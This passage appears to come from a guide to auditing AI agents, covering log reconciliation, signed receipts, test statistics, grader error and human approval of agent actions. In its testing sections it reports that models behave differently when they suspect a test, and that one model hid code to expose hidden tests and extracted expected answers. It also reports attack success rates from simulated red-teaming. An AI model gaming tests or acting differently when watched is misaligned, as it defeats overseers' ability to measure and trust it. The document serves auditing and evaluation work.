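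3. Put both records in the same form, with one time zone, one currency and one spelling of each supplier's name. If the comparison uses hashes, both sides must also write the data in exactly the same way, because a different order of fields gives a different hash.
4. Match each entry to exactly one entry in the other record. Use a shared identifier if there is one, or else the amount, recipient and time.
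5. Go through the bank statement and look for each payment in the log. A payment without a match is missing from the log.
6. Go through the log and look for each payment on the statement. An entry without a match may be invented or altered, or the payment may have failed.
7. Ask the people responsible about whatever is left, and get evidence for their explanations.
8. Test the method by planting a few known changes, and by comparing the log with the wrong month's statement.

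The last step guards against rules so loose that they match anything. When Dai and colleagues compared each of 199 unaltered records with the outside record of a different task, the scripts flagged all 199. When they compared the same records with the outside records of the correct tasks, the scripts flagged one.

Matching totals isn't enough, because the log and the statement might both list 400 payments even though the log is missing one and includes another that was never made. If an amount was altered, the auditor will find two mismatches. For example, if the log shows €250 to Birch and the bank statement shows €2,500, the €250 entry will be missing from the statement and the €2,500 entry from the log, and she has to recognise that they are the same payment. A payment logged on 31 March may also appear on the statement under 1 April, so she needs records from a few days before and after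 the period.

A script can do most of the matching, but people have to explain whatever it can't match. An employee might say that she made the €700 payment herself from the agent's account. The auditor would then ask for the invoice and check whether the employee was logged in at the time.

She also has to judge how independent the second writer is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) suggests grading an audit's independence by who the auditor answers to, what technology the audit runs on and where its evidence comes from. In the worst case of its mathematical model, an internal audit that used the provider's logs and the same model family as the audited agent found nothing. By this standard, a second AI agent that reads the harness's log and agrees with it adds very little evidence.

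### Who signs the receipt

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys seven systems that produce signed receipts for agent actions. In most of them, the agent's side holds the signing key. In Agent Receipts, for example, the agent's platform signs the receipts. Pipelock signs them in a separate program that runs next to the agent, which protects the key from the agent but not from the operator. Such receipts can expose later edits by someone without the key, but they can't settle a dispute with the operator, who could have signed a false receipt or none at all.

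Figuera proposes that the service that receives the agent's request should sign instead. The design is called Sello, and it works like this:

1. The agent presents its authorization token, which contains a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner. The token's issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
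3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
5. It sends the receipt to a public log that outside witnesses co-sign, and the log returns proof that it has included the receipt.
6. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

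Even an operator with complete control of the agent can't forge such a receipt without the service's key. A receipt is less than half a kilobyte, and the service creates one in about half a millisecond, not counting the time to reach the public log.

This is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the record is complete either. An agent that runs a harmful program on its own machine calls no outside service and produces no receipt. The public log might return only ten of its twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests sending receipts to several logs, or having the owner download an entire log and search it herself. A service could also conspire with the operator to sign a false receipt. If the action involved other services, their missing receipts would be suspicious but wouldn't prove fraud.

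Sello protects an agent's owner from the company that runs the agent. Only the owner holds the decryption key, so an owner under audit could show the auditor only the favorable receipts. An auditor who has the agent's token can partly prevent this by finding the encrypted receipts linked to it, counting them, and asking the owner to decrypt every one. She would also need the authorization server's list of tokens, in case the agent used another.

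The main obstacle is that no service issues these receipts, as Figuera says, and services have little reason to start. The survey may also overstate how new the idea is. It scores a system called Signet as lacking signatures by the receiving service, but also describes a version of Signet in which the server signs its responses with its own key. For now, auditors will more often rely on ordinary records from the receiving side, such as bank statements and mail gateway logs.

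#### Anchoring on a public ledger

A firm can also publish its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that publishes checkpoints for batches of 100 events. They estimated the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The recorder added about 48 microseconds per event.

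The advantage is that two organisations in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust with the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a time-stamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler if the organisations already share an auditor, but didn't test their system against either.

The ledger stores only hashes, so if the firm loses the underlying records or refuses to release them, the ledger shows that a log existed but not what was in it. The recorder also captures only actions that pass through the firm's gateway, and its designers state that completeness isn't one of their goals. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running. That would make the gateway harder to bypass, but they haven't built this version.

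| | Signed by the agent's side | Signed by the receiving service | Anchored on a public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the auditor has to trust | The operator, for both truth and completeness | The service, for truth; the public log, to return every receipt | The operator, for truth and completeness at the time of writing |
| Effect of collusion | The operator can lie alone | The operator needs the service's help | The operator can lie alone, but can't revise the lie later |
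| If an action bypasses the usual route | No receipt | A receipt only if the action still reaches a service that issues them | No record to anchor |
| Privacy | Depends on where the operator keeps the receipts | Contents encrypted; outsiders can see which service signed | Only hashes are public; the operator holds the contents |

These methods can be combined. If the bank signs a receipt for each payment and the firm anchors its own log, the auditor can compare the receipts with the log, and neither side can later change its records unnoticed.

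### Keeping enough, but not everything

More complete records help auditors but expose more of people's data. A log of every request a medical agent handles would be excellent evidence, but it would also duplicate many patients' records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends limiting tamper-evidence to the records an audit depends on. Zhao similarly advises that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs. For the payments, those could be the amount, recipient, time and identifier, without the invoice text.

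An auditor rarely needs to read everything in a log. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts each event with its own key, so a firm can show an auditor selected events without revealing the rest. But the recorder derives those keys from a single batch key, so a court that orders the firm to hand over that key can read every event in the batch. A firm can make old records unreadable by destroying the keys, but it isn't settled whether that counts as deletion under European data protection law.

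Draft standards give only limited guidance on what to record. The working-group version of the internet draft on agent authorization requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields leave out the recipient, as the email case showed. No field can reveal that an entry was never written. Zhao therefore proposes that standards require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action, along with regular reconciliation.

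Two other logging standards were nearly finished in September 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, was a final draft, and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. Zhao couldn't access either text, so it isn't clear whether they require a second writer. Auditors should check the published versions before relying on a supplier's statement that its logs conform.

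### What a complete log doesn't settle

If the auditor has matched every payment in both directions and shown that the agent had no other way to pay, she knows what it paid, to whom and when. But the invoice from Cedar may have been for goods that never arrived. If the policy allows payment only for goods received, the log may contain a field marked "received: yes", and a script can confirm that the field is filled in. To check that the goods arrived, somebody has to visit the warehouse, or at least ask the person who filled in the field.

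A payment can also be unwise or harmful even if it follows every rule and all the log entries and hashes are correct. For example, the agent might pay Birch in full while the firm's lawyers are disputing the bill, or pay every supplier early and leave too little money for wages.

The agent's explanation for a payment needs the same caution. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes receipts that link a sentence in an agent's answer to the exact passage it cites and the steps that led to it. In one test, the software rejected all 144 receipts that the researchers had tampered with. But a simple check for shared words accepted all 16 misleading claims, as they expected. For example, a source that says "the supplier was not approved" contains every word of the claim "the supplier was approved". A stricter check, tested on a separate set of claims, still accepted about 7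 per cent of the unsupported ones. The receipts are also reliable only if they are recorded honestly.

An auditor can use the log to choose a sample of payments to check. She might take the ten largest and ten chosen at random, then ask the people who ordered the goods whether the firm should have paid.

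## Reading test results as evidence

An auditor who samples a payment agent's log learns how the agent handled the invoices it received. To learn how it would handle a forged one, someone has to test it. Suppose the firm gives a copy of its agent 300 forged invoices. A second language model, the grader, checks the record of each run and labels every run "not paid". The firm then tells its customers that the agent doesn't pay forged invoices.

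The test shows only how often one version of the agent fails on these 300 invoices, according to this grader. A different version, set of invoices or grader might give a different result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) cautions against comparing its scores for disallowed content with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI also runs those tests without the safeguards used in its products, so the failure rates describe the model, not the product a customer uses.

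### What a clean result rules out

An agent with no failures in a test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets this probability to 5 per cent and solves for p:

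(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent handles 300 forged invoices without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate on such cases is below about 1 per cent, because an agent that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. This limit can be estimated with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tests. If the agent handled 10,000 such cases a day, it could still fail up to about 100 times a day.

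| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day that this allows in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 cases. Most are big enough to provide useful evidence about harms that occur in 1 per cent of cases, but none is big enough for much rarer ones. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a popular suite of 520 prompts.

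The auditor should therefore report the upper bound on the error rate, not just that no errors were observed. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does this for an automatic evaluator that raised no false alarms in 20 trials. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate was 13.9 per cent, within the 20 per cent tolerance the researchers had set beforehand. The paper states that this does not show the evaluator never raises false alarms, and that the result covers only the kinds of case sampled.

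A small test that allows no failures also depends heavily on luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills in which a single safety abort in 100 runs means failure. A skill that aborts 1 per cent of the time still has a 37 per cent chance of passing. A skill that almost never aborts can also fail through bad luck. When the researchers ran four of the failed skills on 300 new layouts each, one had an abort rate close to zero.

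A firm can improve its chance of reporting a clean result by repeating a test and reporting only the best run. An agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 cases in a single run, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. The auditor should ask for every run of the version under test and compare the number of runs with the model supplier's usage records.

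### Repeated and adversarial cases

The bound assumes that every trial is a fresh draw, independent of the others. Test sets rarely work that way. Suppose the firm made its 300 invoices from 12 templates, with 25 small variations of each. An agent that recognises one forgery will probably recognise the other 24. The usual correction is the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 cases per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 invoices carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, so the bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.3 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the clustering to calculate the reported figure.

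Running the same case several times creates a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur re-examines, reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of these were harmful. A reader can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often responses are harmful, which matters more to users.

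The auditor also has to ask what counts as one trial. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of its actions will fail at least once in about 39 per cent of tasks that take 50 actions, if the failures are independent. Often they aren't independent, because an early mistake can cause later ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds for tasks with many steps, but notes that these bounds depend on modelling assumptions that audits don't test.

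An expert who makes 100 attempts to fool the agent, adjusting each one to its last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a fresh start, preferably with another expert. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety unless the method would have worked on a vulnerable agent. In an example Kaur gives with invented numbers, an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, so its failure cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85 per cent of safe systems, its failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. For the payment agent, the auditor could have the firm remove the check on bank details from a test copy, then see whether the same attack succeeds.

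None of this limits what a real fraudster can do. The 1 per cent is an average over the firm's invoices, while a fraudster looks for the one kind that works and sends it repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this with a method that estimates how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small set to the riskiest in a much larger one. From 100 failed attacks, it might forecast whether any of 100,000 would succeed. But the attacks must all be of the same kind, so the forecast doesn't cover a new kind of attack.

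### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The grader can distort the failure rate too. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it leaves unflagged. The rate it reports therefore mixes real failures with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

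true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 60 of 1,000 runs, or 6 per cent, as failures. The estimated true failure rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3 per cent. So the agent failed in about 13 runs, of which the grader caught about 11, and the other 49 or so flags were false alarms. A firm that reported 6 per cent would overstate its agent's failure rate by a factor of more than four.

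The grader's errors can also make the agent look safer than it is. If the same grader flags nothing in 300 independent runs, the zero-failure bound of 1 per cent applies only to the failures it would flag, which are four in five. The bound on all failures is about 1.2 per cent.

To use the correction, the firm needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, which contains cases with known correct labels that the grader also judges. When failures are rare, small changes in these estimates greatly change the result. In the example, a specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.95 would double the estimated failure rate to 2.6 per cent, and 0.94 would reduce it to zero.

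Calibration sets are often too small to measure low failure rates precisely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It was right on 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, a specificity of 0.968. With so few pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. That range may be narrow enough for measuring something common, but it is too wide to tell a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

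The researchers also had to assume that the grader was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs. A grader of forged invoices might well be calibrated on crude forgeries and then miss subtle ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, meaning the grader does barely better than chance.

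When failures are rare, it is often better to have a person read all 60 flagged runs and remove the false alarms, although this won't find the two or three failures the grader missed.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

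*SayDo* (2026) looked for signs that models controlling simulated robots suspected they were being tested. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was available, the reasoning suggested such suspicion in 19 per cent of episodes with a single exchange and 6 per cent of episodes in which the model kept receiving new camera images. Most of the episodes that showed suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39 per cent of the others.

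If suspicion caused that difference, a test in which the model was suspicious half the time would show a failure rate of about 31 per cent, when the rate in ordinary use might be 39 per cent. But the comparison doesn't establish the cause, because a very obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode the model decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

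That episode fits the finding in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) that what a model thinks a test is for affects its behavior. A model that believes someone is measuring its abilities may comply with a request that it would refuse in a safety test. An auditor therefore can't tell from a single figure for evaluation awareness whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results hardly correlated.

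A low figure isn't very reassuring either, because it covers only what a model writes down and the tester can read. In *SayDo*, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support any firm conclusion.

Auditors can get some evidence without reading a model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test cases to look like ordinary use. An auditor could hide forged invoices among genuine ones, use the firm's real suppliers and formats, and compare the agent's failure rate with its rate on the original test. If the agent does much worse on the realistic version, the auditor shouldn't rely on the original.

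OpenAI goes further by replaying real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model write the final reply in each, and graded the replies automatically. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. When it tried the method on the previous model, the forecasts typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2.

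This is probably the most realistic of these tests, but grader error matters a lot at such low rates. Even a grader with 99.99 per cent specificity would raise about ten false alarms per 100,000 turns, which is more than the forecast rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and mainly compares one simulated model with another, so that some of the errors cancel out. The replay also covers only the last reply in a chat, so it can't show what an agent would do over 50 tool calls.

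### Cheating and faulty tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Lu points out that an agent that fails at first can make a new plan, try another tool or look for information elsewhere, and may reach the goal in a way nobody intended.

METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

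| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

All three figures come from the same runs, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for the wrong skill, and leaving out those runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

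These figures concern ability, but an agent can also cheat on a safety test. If the payment agent finds a file that lists the forged invoices, it can reject all 300 without examining any of them. The auditor and the firm have to look for such runs, because a cheated pass looks like any other pass in the totals. They should agree beforehand how to count these runs, and the report should include the number found. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the auditor should keep the exact prompts.

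Sometimes the test is at fault. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems that tests an agent's code automatically. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Nobody knows whether the increase in scores from this earlier exposure roughly offsets the decrease from the faulty tests.

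The auditor can plant cases whose result she already knows, as she can when reconciling two records. She can also apply the trivial baseline that Zhao recommends, which for the payment test is an agent that never pays anybody. That agent would score 300 out of 300, so the firm needs to include genuine invoices and report how many of them the agent being tested paid.

### Checking what the agent changed

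As with logs, the best evidence about a payment comes from the bank account, not the agent. The agent may say it refused to pay an invoice when it has already sent the money.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, built a testing system called VERA on this principle. Each test case consists of a harmful outcome, a starting state for the simulated services, and a short program that checks whether the outcome occurred. For a test of credential theft, for example, the system first puts an email containing a password into a mailbox. After the run, the program uses the strongest available evidence:

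1. It looks at the final state of the services, such as sent messages, payments or changed files.
2. If that can't settle the question, it looks at the recorded tool calls, which show what the agent tried to do but not always whether it worked.
3. It uses the agent's own words only when the words are the harm, for example if the agent reveals a password in its reply.

The researchers generated 1,600 cases from about 800 papers on agent safety. They ran the cases on OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code, using several underlying models. In the attacks, another AI agent played a malicious user and had up to ten turns to get the harmful result. In some runs, it could also alter what the tools returned.

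| Setting | What counts as success | Average | Range across the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The harm occurred | 90.6% | 82.8% to 95.2% |
| Malicious user and altered tool results | The harm occurred | 93.9% | 89.1% to 97.8% |
| Ordinary task, no attack | The agent completed the task | 70.5% | 58.0% to 80.1% |

These numbers are alarming, but they measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds in a simulated environment, on cases the system had selected as workable. They don't mean that the agents cause harm in nine out of ten ordinary tasks. The lower figure for ordinary tasks is also hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues attribute it mainly to the stricter checks, which require every part of the task to be right. They also say that failures can come from a badly built starting state or a faulty checking program, and that OpenClaw's low score partly reflects technical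 breakdowns.

A language model wrote the checking programs. Each program always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, but that verdict can still be wrong. The study offers only indirect evidence of the programs' accuracy, based on patterns in the results, and doesn't report a comparison with human judgements. The programs also run only when the attacking agent reports success. This keeps false claims of success from being counted, but if the agent causes harm without noticing, the attack is recorded as harmless. An auditor who uses such a system should run the checks after every attack and have a person review a sample of the verdicts.

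Checking only the final state can also miss harm that doesn't alter that state. If the agent reads the payroll file and changes nothing, the files look the same afterwards, and only an access record would show that the agent read it.

### Testing software that an agent wrote

Coding agents raise a related problem because they often write both a program and its tests. If such an agent wrote the firm's payment software, passed tests show only that the program does what the agent tested for.

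*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured how much an independent tester adds. The experiment was repeated five times on each of three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program from a specification, along with its own tests. A fresh copy of the same model, which hadn't seen the first copy's conversation or tests, then wrote new tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the code. The researchers had prepared 46 faulty versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected.

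| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 95.4% |
| A model from another company, GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The researchers registered their main hypotheses and methods before running the experiment, which makes the result more credible. But the result still depends on few faults. The fresh copy did better on 11, worse on one, and no differently on the other 34. It had no advantage on the equipment service.

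The two differed on subtle faults. For example, the payment service had to recognise when the same user repeated a request. One planted fault tied this check to the user's login session, so a request repeated after a new login could go through twice. The original author had handled this case correctly in its own program but never tested it. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances, while the fresh copy's tests found them in six of ten.

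Sion and April tested only one outside model, and it may have been worse at writing tests. Their result is therefore not enough to conclude that an outside model is no more independent than a fresh copy. The experiment also couldn't show whether independent tests stop bad software, because every program the first model wrote passed the researchers' own hidden tests.

The study did show that the fresh copy's tests can block good software. Used as an automatic gate before release, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Much of this came from an error in the researchers' own harness, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. That error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers counted as invalid, and it was found after the model that wrote the programs flagged the failures as incorrect. With the error fixed, the gate would still have blocked eight of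 the 15. A person therefore has to read the failed tests before acting on them, and somebody has to test the harness.

The independent tester also exposed gaps in the specification, a benefit that detection rates don't measure. When it worked from the specification alone, it nearly always found at least one question that the specification left open and that only the people who want the software can answer, such as whether an empty payment identifier is valid.

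### What people have to decide

Someone first has to choose which harms to test for. Testing the agent on 300 forged invoices doesn't show whether it would pay a genuine invoice twice or send a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The auditor can compare the list of tests with the firm's past incidents, the complaints it has received and the agent's permissions, and ask the people who pay invoices what worries them.

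They also have to judge whether the test cases resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts had a text-similarity score of about 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real queries. They may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may look nothing like ordinary queries. But a clean result on them is weak evidence about ordinary use unless someone can explain why it should carry over.

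A realistic test case can still make the task too easy. If the test invoice comes with a note that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, the agent only has to react to the warning. In actual use, it would have to open the supplier's file and notice the change. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested looking for evidence and responding to it separately in four leading models. The models that looked most often weren't necessarily the ones that stopped most often after finding a problem. The auditor should therefore include some cases in which nothing prompts the agent to look.

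Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to set the tolerable failure rate, and that choice determines how much testing the firm needs. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an agent is equally likely to have a given failure rate or half that rate, and regards approving the worse agent as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 915 trials without a failure if the higher rate were 1 per cent, but 92,097 if it were 0.01 per cent. For harms that rare, the firm will usually do better to make them impossible or limit the damage, for example by having the bank refuse payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list.

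Finally, people have to decide which changes require a new test. A new model or payment tool clearly requires one, and a reworded instruction or a supplier that sends invoices in another language might too. But a small retest will catch only large changes. By Kaur's calculation, a firm needs about 3,700 cases for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The firm can learn more from fewer cases by testing both versions on the same ones and examining those where the results differ, as *ANI-Gamut* (2026) does when it replays the same faults under different conditions. Until the results are in, someone has to decide whether the new version may pay invoices, and up to what amount.

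## Checking that human approval is real

Testing can't rule out every failure, so many firms also have a person approve an agent's riskier actions. For the payment agent, an employee might see each payment on a screen and click "approve" or "refuse" before the bank receives it. If the firm claims that a person approves every payment, the auditor has four facts to check.

| Fact | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
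|---|---|---|
| Someone pressed the button | The interface's log | The harness may have written a false entry, or the agent may have pressed the button itself |
| An authorised person pressed it | The authorization server's record of the account, and a list of who could approve payments that day | Someone else may have used the account |
| That person approved these exact details | A grant that names the details, compared with the bank's record | The grant may leave out a detail that matters |
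| That person understood them | No record | |

A script can check most of the evidence in the first three rows, including whether the approval came before the payment. The order matters because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible action is just notifying the person, who can no longer control it.

The approver's identity is hard to prove. Zhao's proofs assume that the account's holder gave any approval recorded while the account was signed in. A firm can make this more likely by requiring a security key for each approval, but the auditor still has to ask whether colleagues share accounts or approve payments from each other's unlocked computers.

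### Tying an approval to its details

Suppose the employee approves a payment of €900 to Cedar. The authorization server issues a grant that names Cedar's account number, the amount and the hash of the invoice. If the agent then pays a different account, a script can find the mismatch by comparing the grant with the bank statement. Brömme recommends also keeping hashes of the approval request and the decision, so that nobody can later change either one unnoticed.

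If the grant doesn't include the amount, it covers a payment of €9,000 just as well as one of €900. Zhao's Corollary 2 extends this point to any policy that requires a person to approve each action along with its "effect-setting arguments", the details that determine what the action does. If the independent records lack such an approval for even one action, no rule that is always right can return "supported".

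The proof again compares two possible worlds. In one, the employee approved a payment of €900 to Cedar. In the other, she approved a payment to Cedar but not the amount. The server's record is the same in both because it has no field for the amount, and the harness's log can be the same too, so no rule based only on these records can distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, a click recorded only by the chat interface, like the one for tx-23, can't support a claim of approval.

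Even a complete grant doesn't show what was on the approver's screen. If the harness produces the approval page, the harness could display €900 while requesting a grant for €9,000. The auditor should find out which system displays the details, and prefer one that the agent's team doesn't control.

The details can also be exact but give the approver very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Including the script's hash in the grant would prove that the agent ran the approved version, but the approver would still have to read the script to know what she was approving.

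### Why understanding leaves no record

The server can prove that the employee approved a €900 payment to Cedar's new account, but not that she noticed the account was new. Recording more of what she does on screen helps only a little. A log might show that she had the invoice open for 40 seconds, but she may have been on the phone instead of reading it.

A reviewer who approves payments may not be checking them, and one reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for evidence against it. After several hundred correct payments, she may expect the next one to be correct. The log records the same click whether or not she checked the payment.

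Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence of understanding or awareness. A firm could therefore have a perfect log of confirmations and still be unable to show that its overseers meet these requirements.

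The firm may also need people to click to approve some actions before the agent takes them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an action afterwards isn't enough if it is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, it says, people need a way to intervene first, such as a confirmation prompt.

### How carefully people review requests

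Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may, but the rate doesn't prove it, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

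An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It missed only six that the testers caught, so using both would have blocked 943. However, Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

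People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the tasks required.

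The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell why their results are so far apart. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions, so they had little time to get tired. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, probably a far larger share than most approvers see at work. An auditor therefore can't use either figure as an estimate for her own firm's approvers.

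People who carefully check the code an agent writes may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67 per cent among the rest, which is not a reliable difference. An auditor can therefore infer little from a team's good record of code review about how it handles permission requests.

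Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful either. In the same survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use might explain part of the difference.

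In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Just under half of those who answered said they read permission requests carefully, about a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual behavior may well be worse.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on such accounts. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the basic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, and in 79 per cent of the tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study covered finished code, not permission requests, but an approver who feels sure of her decisions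 could be wrong in the same way.

### What a script can measure

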